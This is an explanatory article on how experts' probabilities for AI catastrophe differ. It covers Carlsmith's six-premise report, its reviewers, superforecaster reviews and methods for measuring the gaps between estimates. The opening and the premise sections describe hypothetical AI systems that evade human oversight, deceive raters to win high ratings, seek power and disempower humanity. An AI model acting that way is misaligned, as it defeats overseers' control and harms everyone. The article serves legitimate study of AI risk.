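# Expert disagreement about AI catastrophe after reports, reviews and forecasting exercises

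## What the estimates measure and when a gap counts as narrower

AI catastrophe refers to very bad outcomes that advanced artificial intelligence might cause, from mass death to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly overview of extinction risks, describes three routes. First, people may use AI to fight more destructive wars, or AI may help a conflict escalate. Second, AI may advance other sciences, such as biology, faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. Third, developers may build a system that plans better than people do and then lose control of it. This third route is the most discussed and has the most direct link to extinction. Even without malice, a system whose goals differed from human ones might treat human oversight as an obstacle, get around it, and remake the environment with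 no regard for whether people could live there.

Informed people disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Well-known individuals differ even more. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%; Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, above 95%; Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for helping to develop modern AI, at 20%; and Yann LeCun, who shared that award, below 0.01%. Such lists need some care because sources can give different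 figures for the same person. Grey and Segerie put Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the award, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his figure as 50%.

Since 2021, several projects have addressed this disagreement through argument synthesis, collecting and ordering existing arguments in a report, review or structured discussion without running experiments or making new observations. The hope is that people disagree partly because they have not seen the same arguments or weighed them with the same care. Examples include Joe Carlsmith's long 2021 report, a 2022 forecasting tournament, and an eight-week discussion between opposed groups in 2023.

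Funders had a practical reason to pay for this work. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* recounts how Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, could count as the home of expertise on these risks. Others at the organisation thought that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably anticipate breakthroughs. A funder in that position has no established profession to consult, so it needs the arguments laid out and examined. Forecasters had their own interest in the work. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the call for volunteers for the 2022 tournament, promised that teams would write explanations good enough to change other people's views in the right direction.

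### A probability for something that has never happened

A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance is expressing a degree of belief, not a frequency. The forecaster finds the event about as credible as drawing the one black ball from an urn of twenty. Forecasters who give probabilities for many ordinary events can check whether they are well calibrated. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a meteorologist gave a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can check a forecast of a single unprecedented event this way. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected ratings from 272 experts and warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

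One response is to consult superforecasters, generalists whose short-range forecasts have proved accurate. The name comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments on world events identified the most accurate participants. Superforecasters' record covers mostly geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, notes that the average question in the competition behind much of this evidence stayed open for 214 days. It also cites work by Tetlock and others on 25-year horizons, where experts still beat simple extrapolation on some types of question but did much worse than at short range. Nobody knows how far accuracy falls over the better part of a century. Domain experts, whom researchers choose for their knowledge of AI or of another risk, usually lack even the short-range record, so neither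 group's credentials settle whose estimates to trust.

Incentives and question wording also make the estimates harder to interpret. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander notes that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world, and asks whether this lowers practised forecasters' estimates. When researchers asked the public for odds instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Readers debated this result in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post releasing its report on the 2022 tournament. An institute employee replied that experts with settled views, and superforecasters used to handling probabilities, would probably be less susceptible to the effect. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be far larger than the difference between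 0.4% and 0.1%.

### Different definitions and different dates

Two people may give different numbers because they disagree or because they answered different questions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he includes harm from people, organisations and states as well as from the model itself, and he gives no date. His figure is often listed beside estimates of extinction from loss of control, which is a narrower event.

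Some estimates are also conditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of the researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if someone develops AI that can outperform humans at every task. A respondent who gives a 10% chance on that condition, and thinks there is a 60% chance that such AI will be developed, has an unconditional probability of 6% for an extremely bad outcome from such AI.

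The studies use quite different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post on the results, gives the tournament's two definitions. Rosenberg and colleagues, at the same institute, wrote a stricter definition for the 2023 discussion.

| Exercise | What has to happen | By when |
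|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | No date |
| Carlsmith's report | Existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, from AI systems that seek power | 2070 |
| 2022 tournament, "catastrophe" | At least 10% of all humans die within five years | 2100 |
| 2022 tournament, "extinction" | The human population falls to 5,000 or fewer | 2100 |
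| 2023 discussion (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Extinction; or, for a million years, a population below 1 million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year | Beginning before 2100 |
| Expert study (Saeri and colleagues) | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation | Late 2030 |

The tournament and Saeri and colleagues use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. The tournament's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues require about 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more damage than that. Their experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which may not conflict with a superforecaster's 2% for the tournament's much larger one. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge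 that their experts may have had different harms in mind for the same risk, with some counting financial losses because these are easy to measure.

A few of these outcomes include others, which limits the probabilities a person can consistently give. A person's probability of an outcome by 2100 cannot be lower than their probability of the same outcome by 2070. Extinction entails the loss of far more than 10% of humanity, so the figure for catastrophe should not fall below the figure for extinction, unless the dying takes longer than five years. Disempowerment does not fit into this order. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision while eight billion people lived on in comfort, the survey question would cover that outcome, but the tournament's definitions and the 2023 definition would not, because population and output would both stay high.

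Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same 22 people to estimate the probability of several outcomes. Half were a concerned group, selected for high estimates of AI existential catastrophe, and half were a sceptical group, selected for low ones. At the end of the project, the median estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. For a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, they were 40% and 30%. Although the people and arguments were the same throughout, the groups appear deeply divided on the first outcome and only mildly divided on the last.

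Surveys can also differ in both wording and audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the 2023 survey question for the audience of an event at Harvard and got a median answer of about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. The audience had chosen to come, they answered in ranges instead of exact numbers, the organisers had added the qualifier "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the tenfold difference.

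### Three ways to measure a gap

Even when two people answer exactly the same question, the distance between them has no single size. The plainest measure is the difference in percentage points. A second is the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller. The third uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

log-odds(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

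The gap is then the difference between the two people's log-odds. By Bayes' rule, evidence that both people interpret in the same way shifts their log-odds by the same amount, wherever they started, so the gap stays the same.

The measures can conflict. In an invented example, one person's estimate starts at 20% and another's at 1%. After both read the same report, their estimates are 10% and 0.4%.

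| | Before | After | The gap has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 20% and 1% | 10% and 0.4% | |
| Percentage points | 19 | 9.6 | Halved |
| Ratio | 20 | 25 | Grown |
| Log-odds | −1.39 and −4.60, gap 3.21 | −2.20 and −5.52, gap 3.32 | Grown slightly |

The first person's estimate fell by ten percentage points and the second's by only 0.6, but in log-odds the second's fell slightly more, by 0.92 against 0.81. The report most likely reassured them about equally and left their outlooks as far apart as before. It would be misleading to say that the report halved their disagreement, even though the gap in percentage points did halve.

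The gap between real estimates can also widen by one measure and narrow by others. From the first to the second pair of medians in Rosenberg and colleagues, the gap widens from about 20 to 31 percentage points, while the ratio falls from 167 to 32 and the log-odds gap from 5.34 to 3.84.

Which measure matters depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit decisions about how much to spend on preventing a fixed loss, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Log-odds are better for judging whether discussion brought two people's views closer. The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on whether one compares probabilities of disaster or of survival. Estimates of 20% and 1% for disaster differ by a factor of 20, while the corresponding 80% and 99% for survival differ by a factor of 1.24. The difference in log-odds is 3.21 either way. However, an answer of exactly 0%,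 which some of the surveyed researchers gave, is infinitely far from every other answer in log-odds. A gap counts as narrower without qualification only when it shrinks on all three measures. When they conflict, a claim of convergence means little unless the measure is specified.

### What a study needs before it can credit the arguments

Even if a gap shrinks on every measure, researchers need estimates from the same people before and after the synthesis, and a record of why each person changed their estimate, to credit the synthesis. Ideally, they also need a comparison group that did not receive it.

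Dropout can easily break the requirement to compare the same people. If five participants estimate 30% and five estimate 5%, the median is 17.5%. If three of those at 30% then leave, the median falls to 5% even though nobody has changed their mind. According to a reader's comment under the institute's announcement, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left the 2022 tournament before the end.

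Regression to the mean is harder to see. Any probability a person states includes some noise from their mood, the question's wording and what they read that morning. People selected for extreme answers will therefore, on average, give less extreme ones the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. A project that recruits opposed camps selects people this way. Asking everyone twice before the discussion starts would show how much their answers vary without it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues for questioning one panel repeatedly to tell real updating from noise.

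News during a study can also narrow a gap. The 2023 discussion ran in April and May, just after OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. If Rosenberg and colleagues had recorded only the numbers, readers would have credited the discussion with the change. A gap may also close because experts correct a misreading of the question, without changing their minds about AI. Saeri and colleagues ran their study in three anonymous rounds partly so that experts who had misunderstood a definition could correct themselves.

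Averages can hide changes within a group. Over the eight weeks of the 2023 discussion, the sceptical group's median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% while its mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether the group became more worried depends on the statistic used. Its final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a span of almost ten units of log-odds and nearly twice the distance between the two groups' medians. Members of a group can converge without either group's median changing, and the medians can move closer while a few people at the extremes move further away. A narrow spread also does not prove that anyone has learned much. Kauk put the survey question to 241 AI language models and found that the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks this agreement is unlikely to reflect independent judgment, since the models probably echo published polls and other human writing.

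Participants' own accounts of why their estimates changed help with these problems, though people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. A comparison group is a better safeguard because its members see the same news and their answers are just as noisy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used one on a small scale. He had 111 AI experts rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after they read a short passage randomly assigned by software. Three of the passages warned of dangers from technology. The fourth, a magazine article on blocking the malicious use of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and they rated the statements on a five-point scale rather than giving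 probabilities. Reading a short passage is also very different from reading a full report or spending eight weeks in discussion.

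## A long report and its invited reviews

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He wanted to state the core argument for concern about AI so explicitly that a reader who disagreed could point to the step they rejected. He broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. Open Philanthropy then invited other people to read the report and give their own probabilities.

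The argument covers only the loss of control over AI systems with faulty objectives, not the misuse of systems that work as intended. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the deadline because many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right.

### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith worries about systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also models the world well enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. Because power is useful for almost any objective, such a system would have a reason to seek it, an idea that writers on AI risk call instrumental convergence. Unlike nuclear contamination, which spreads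 and is hard to clean up, a system that seeks power could actively resist efforts to stop it.

| Premise, assuming that those above it are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
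| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this goes far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast. He drew on other research at Open Philanthropy, did not defend the number in the report, and invited readers to substitute their own. He assigned 80% to incentives because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the jobs people want AI to do. These properties might also emerge as by-products of training. However, collections of specialised systems might do the same jobs without amounting to an APS system.

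Much of the report discusses how difficult alignment is. The premise compares two kinds of system. The safe kind must never seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets, which is a fairly lenient standard because it ignores how the system might behave in others. In a talk at Harvard in March 2022, Carlsmith described two reasons why even this could be hard. Developers have to train a system on some measurable stand-in for what they want, such as a person's rating, and a capable enough system might get a high rating by deceiving the person. Training also selects for behaviour without fixing the objective behind it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. Carlsmith nevertheless thought it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many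 problems, and fear of lawsuits and regulation to make companies hesitate. He gave the premise a 40% probability.

If safe systems were much harder to build and the incentives to deploy were strong, Carlsmith expected less careful developers to deploy unsafe ones, so he put the chance of high-impact failures at 65%. The threshold for such failures, a trillion dollars of damage, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far short of the disempowerment of humanity. He put the chance that these failures would lead to disempowerment at 40%, because he expected smaller failures to come first and provoke a response, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to cut back on nuclear power. He admitted that he had not thought much about the last premise.

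*AI Probability Trees*, a reader's summary of the report, uses the same numbers to calculate the share of possible futures that end in each outcome. In 35% of them nobody can build APS systems by 2070, and in 31% safe ones are not much harder to build. Together these make up about two-thirds of the total. The incentives are too weak in 13%, the failures stay below a trillion dollars in 7%, and humanity recovers from a larger disaster in 8%. The last premise removes less than half a percentage point.

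Carlsmith warned that his 5% estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind, and that his most pessimistic inputs gave about 40%. The estimate is also a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried to account for two more general doubts: detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

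### The reviewers and their answers

Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews, and Carlsmith published the twelve whose writers agreed to it in a post titled *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Four are by academic philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace), and one is by Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had warned about the dangers of AI for years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Neel Nanda wrote one each. The other two are anonymous, one by a software engineer on an AI research team and one by an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

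The reviewers completed a survey as well as writing comments. The published table has a column for each premise, an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a summary of each reviewer's objections. The overall figure did not have to equal the product of the six. Carlsmith wrote replies to some of the comments. Seven of the twelve reviewers cover the whole range of views:

| Reviewer | Overall probability | Main objections |
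|---|---|---|
| Soares | Over 77% | APS systems will come sooner; society will respond badly even to clear warnings; a chain of premises pulls the estimate down |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | His median date for APS systems is 2030; useful warnings may never come; a high-impact failure would very probably end in disempowerment |
| Lifland | 30% | The report underrates the problem of having many developers, all of whom must avoid disaster |
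| Levinstein | 12% | People might hand over power voluntarily; safe AI systems might hold unsafe ones in check |
| Wallace | 2% | APS systems are a long way off; learning to build them probably means learning how their goals work |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | APS systems will come later; the case for instrumental convergence is weaker than stated; training against power-seeking may be easy |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | The report needs a positive argument for instrumental convergence; disempowerment is unlikely to be permanent |

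The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. The median of all twelve is a little under 3%, but it means little because Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, and different reviewers could have produced a very different median. The spread is more informative, because the reviewers had read a long and careful argument closely enough to criticise it step by step, and their estimates still ranged from practically impossible to more likely than not.

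Some of the disagreement may come from misunderstanding. The anonymous computer scientist put the last premise far below 0.1%, which the table marks as a possible misreading. Soares warned that he had replaced the definition of APS systems with his own idea of AI "worth worrying about", so some of his apparent disagreement might come from that substitution. A second round would have let reviewers correct such problems, but the table has only one set of answers for each person.

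The reviewers also gave all of those answers after reading the report, so we can't tell from them whether it narrowed the gap between its readers. They didn't all answer at the same time, either. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 was released, so differences between reviewers may partly reflect what had happened in AI by the time they wrote.

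### Where the readers part ways

The six columns let a reader see which premises a disagreement comes from. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to about 0.4%, a ratio of about 107.5. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, we can calculate how much each premise contributes to that ratio. On alignment difficulty, for example, Kokotajlo's 75% is five times Garfinkel's 15%. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 107.5 is 4.68, so this premise accounts for 34% of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

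| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 30% | 2.6 | 20% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 34% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.3 | 6% |
| Product | 44% | 0.4% | 107.5 | 100% (the rounded shares add up to 101%) |

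No single premise accounts for the disagreement. If Garfinkel adopted Kokotajlo's number for alignment difficulty and kept his own for the other premises, his product would rise to about 2%, less than a twentieth of Kokotajlo's. If he also adopted Kokotajlo's number for disempowerment, it would reach about 6%, a seventh of Kokotajlo's. In practice, he might not keep his other numbers. Someone who learned that alignment was much harder than expected could easily become more worried about the later steps too, and the calculation would then understate the effect of that discovery.

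Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agree on timelines, at 77% and 75%, and both put the last premise at 98%. More than 80% of the difference between them comes from alignment difficulty, which Thorstad puts at 0.1%, and disempowerment, which he puts at 0.5%. Wallace differs from Kokotajlo mainly over when APS systems will arrive. He gives them a 10% chance by 2070, which accounts for about 63% of the difference on the five premises that both answered. If the earlier premises are true, he thinks high-impact failures are slightly more likely than Kokotajlo does. A reviewer with a low overall estimate may therefore reject one step of the argument and accept much of the rest, and two reviewers with low estimates may doubt different steps. For example, Wallace and the anonymous engineer both give 2% overall, but the engineer puts timelines at 90% and high-impact failures at only 10%.

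Soares and Carlsmith both gave probabilities for a shorter version of the argument, which Carlsmith included in an appendix. It has three premises: APS systems become possible, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of about 5%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. The third premise accounts for about 55% of the difference.

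Their written exchange explains much of that 55%. Soares thinks that few AI systems will ever be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale probably won't come. If one did, he expects society would make little use of it. He points to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost trillions and did not stop researchers from making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but noted that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters, drew strong reactions. He then imagined a case in which an AI system tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, kills 50 million people, and loses only after governments turn off the internet. He thought this would surely lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that it might, but he did not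 expect a disaster to fall within so narrow a range.

The two therefore ended closer on what people would do after such a disaster than on whether one would happen. Carlsmith guessed that they disagreed more widely because he was somewhat more optimistic about many separate matters, including how fast AI improves, how hard alignment is and how competent institutions are. No single difference was decisive, but together they were enough to produce the gap between 5% and 77%.

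In the same replies, Carlsmith wrote that he had been thinking of revising his number for disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage and humanity's loss of control might occur together more often than he had allowed. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no reasons and no new numbers for the premises. If only the disempowerment premise had changed, it would have had to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the overall estimate to 10%. That is a large change for one consideration to explain, so he may well have raised several numbers at once. The new estimate is also just outside the range over which his old one had varied with his mood. This was the clearest change of mind in the whole exercise, and Carlsmith had spent far longer on the arguments than any reviewer.

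### Whether multiplying premises lowers the answer

Soares objects to Carlsmith's method as well as his numbers. If someone divides a claim into *n* steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each one, they will tend to give each step about 50%, and the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the claim is about. Six steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5%, which falls between the two, reflects the format more than the evidence, an error that he and others call the multi-stage fallacy.

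The arithmetic is wrong only if people fail to update each probability as they go down the list, but the error can then be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is careless about AI. In a careless world, each of three premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, and in a careful world each has a 20% chance. Each premise alone then has a 34% chance of being true, and multiplying the three probabilities gives about 4%. The correct answer is about 15%. If the first premise is true, the world is more likely than not careless, so the probability of the second rises to 57%. If the second is also true, the probability of the third rises to 78%. People find this updating hard because they have to seriously imagine that something they think unlikely has already happened.

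Carlsmith had raised the same difficulty in the report and made some allowance for it. He gave high-impact failures a 65% probability largely because the earlier premises, if true, would mean that people were building unsafe systems and were tempted to use them. He offered the three-premise version partly as a check, and it also gave about 5%. He admitted that the check was weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

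He also restated the argument as a case for survival, in which humanity is safe if any one of the premises fails, and this gave about a 95% chance of survival. Soares answered that this repeats the problem in reverse, because a list of ways to escape, each given a moderate probability, will always make escape look likely. He suggested instead listing what humanity needs in order to survive. If survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously, someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would arrive at a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the exercise useful but doubted that survival requires all three, since researchers might, for instance, solve an easy problem in less than twenty years or without being especially competent.

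Lifland's version of the objection starts from an analogy with board games, where good players look for positions from which they can expect to win. For AI, such a position would be one in which no developer anywhere will use a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular system will cause a disaster, so they easily forget how many developers must all avoid causing one. The right probabilities for some premises may then be very high, but people hesitate to give them for fear of seeming overconfident. Carlsmith replied that the overall probability of a good future depends on much outside his subject, such as the misuse of safe systems. He accepted that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system.

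Carlsmith's main defence is that some claims do depend on many things going a certain way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon after be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to separate the parts and multiply their probabilities. Combining them into one premise would hide how much has to happen. The skill is to divide an argument where its real uncertainties are and, if a common cause links several steps, to make that cause a separate premise. Carlsmith thought at least three separate claims were unavoidable: that AI of this kind arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. He also doubted that scenarios outside his six premises made up more than half of the risk.

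The reviews give some idea of the size of the effect. Soares got about 77% with the shorter list and about 69% when he put rough numbers on all six premises. That is a fall of about 0.4 in log-odds, while his 77% is about 4.1 away from Carlsmith's 5%. The longer list therefore explains very little of their disagreement, although Soares knew about the fallacy and could guard against it. Most of the other reviewers answered all six questions, and the products of their answers still ranged from 0.00002% to 44%. Their estimates would have been much closer together if the format had pushed everyone towards 1 in 64. It may still have lowered many of them, and it would have had the largest effect on people who think a common cause links the premises.

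Kokotajlo is the only reviewer whose overall probability is well above the product of his individual estimates, at 65% against 44%. He shared the worry about multi-stage arguments and also thought the views of more pessimistic people deserved some weight. For Garfinkel, Tarsney, Nanda and several others, the overall figure matches the product almost exactly, so it offers no independent check on the multiplication. Lifland's 30% is also just the product of his six numbers, though he would go up to 35–40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way. Open Philanthropy later funded reviews of the report by 21 superforecasters, who answered almost the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with a new question about the multi-stage fallacy.

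## Superforecasters' reviews of the same report

In 2022, the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started a project to find out how people with a proven forecasting record would judge the same argument that Carlsmith's invited reviewers had assessed. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments and sells superforecasters' predictions.

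In September 2022, 21 superforecasters gave their probabilities for the six premises, each working alone. The published data label ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team and challenge each other's views, and other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round of updates and took the median of everyone's latest answer. The forecasters also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) would exist, and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

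| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

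Although the superforecasters had good records on short-range questions, before the discussion they disagreed with each other about as widely as the invited reviewers had. One gave an overall probability of 0.0%, and the other numerical answers ran from 0.000002% to 15%, a ratio of 7.5 million. Three answers were above Carlsmith's 5%, and two matched it.

The data Carlsmith published contain only medians for May 2023, so they can't show whether the discussion brought the superforecasters closer together. The median superforecaster's overall estimate did move closer to Carlsmith's original one. The gap shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 4, the ratio between the two fell from 17 to 5, and the difference in log-odds fell from 2.9 to 1.7. But on every one of the six premises, the median moved further from his number. The superforecasters ended up more convinced than before both that dangerous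 AI would be built and that people would keep control of it.

The discussion may not have caused either change. The May medians include people who had not answered in September. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the eight months between the two rounds, which could easily have raised the median for timelines. As with the invited reviewers, there is no record of what the forecasters thought before they read the report.

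### Where the low figures come from

The superforecasters' May 2023 medians for the first three of Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. With the fourth premise included, their medians imply about a 10% chance that AI systems seeking power will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, a little below Carlsmith's 14%.

Almost all of the disagreement is about what happens next. Carlsmith put the chance that failures on this scale would permanently disempower humanity at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%. The last two premises account for about 92% of the difference between the two products on a logarithmic scale. The superforecasters' position is also nearly the reverse of that of Soares, who doubted that a disaster of this middling size would happen at all, while their numbers imply that 19 out of 20 such disasters would stop short of a permanent loss of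 control. Carlsmith and the superforecasters would give much the same answer about whether to prepare for very costly AI accidents, but very different answers about whether humanity could recover from one.

Like the invited reviewers, individual forecasters reached low figures for different reasons, so a reply that satisfied one might not affect the others. One of the AI experts was certain that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems and that safe ones would be much harder to make, but put the probability of high-impact failures at 0.001%. A non-expert put the last two premises at 40% and 95%, close to Carlsmith's numbers, and reached an overall estimate of 0.1% mainly by giving APS systems only a 5% chance of being feasible by 2070. Another non-expert put alignment difficulty at 5% and disempowerment at 1%.

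The AI experts gave a lower median overall answer than the non-experts, at about 0.15% among the ten experts and 0.35% among the eight non-experts who gave a single number. The experts were more pessimistic about alignment difficulty (65% against 40%) and more optimistic about high-impact failures (13.5% against 40%). The groups differed most on the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, with a median of 20% among experts and 96.5% among non-experts. Expertise in AI has little obvious bearing on that question. With about ten people in each group, a few unusual readings of the wording could have produced the whole difference.

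### Numbers that fit together badly

The May 2023 medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the superforecasters' overall answer of 1%. The two figures can differ without anyone making a mistake, because the median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians. For example, if three people give an argument's two premises 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the median for each premise is 50%, and the medians multiply to 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median product is 9%. Something similar probably happened in September 2022, when the medians multiplied to 0.9% and the median overall answer was 0.3%. In May 2023 the overall answer was instead higher than the product of the medians, so the fact that people doubt different steps can't be the whole explanation.

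Some forecasters gave overall answers far above the product of the probabilities they assigned to the premises. One expert's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but their overall answer was 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, but their overall answer was 5%. A non-expert whose probabilities multiply to about 0.0002% answered "20% or around 0%". Multiplying may have given these people an answer they didn't believe, as Soares had warned.

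They may also have misread the premises. The expert who answered 5% overall put the last three premises at 7%, 5% and 6%. These are hard to reconcile with the overall figure if they are conditional probabilities, but they would make sense if the expert forgot the conditions and estimated each time how likely events were to go that far. If several people did this, the medians for the last premises are too low, and part of the apparent optimism about recovery comes from the survey's format. For about a dozen of the 21, however, the overall answer is equal or very close to the product of their probabilities for the premises.

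The superforecasters also gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but AGI only a 40% chance of existing by then. Carlsmith noted that these forecasts are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he wondered whether they differ enough. An APS system needs to excel at only one kind of work that brings power, and it may be feasible without anyone having built it. AGI usually requires much broader abilities. If every AGI would also count as an APS system, the two figures imply that AGI does not exist by 2070 in at least half of the futures where APS systems are feasible by then, which seems high but not absurd.

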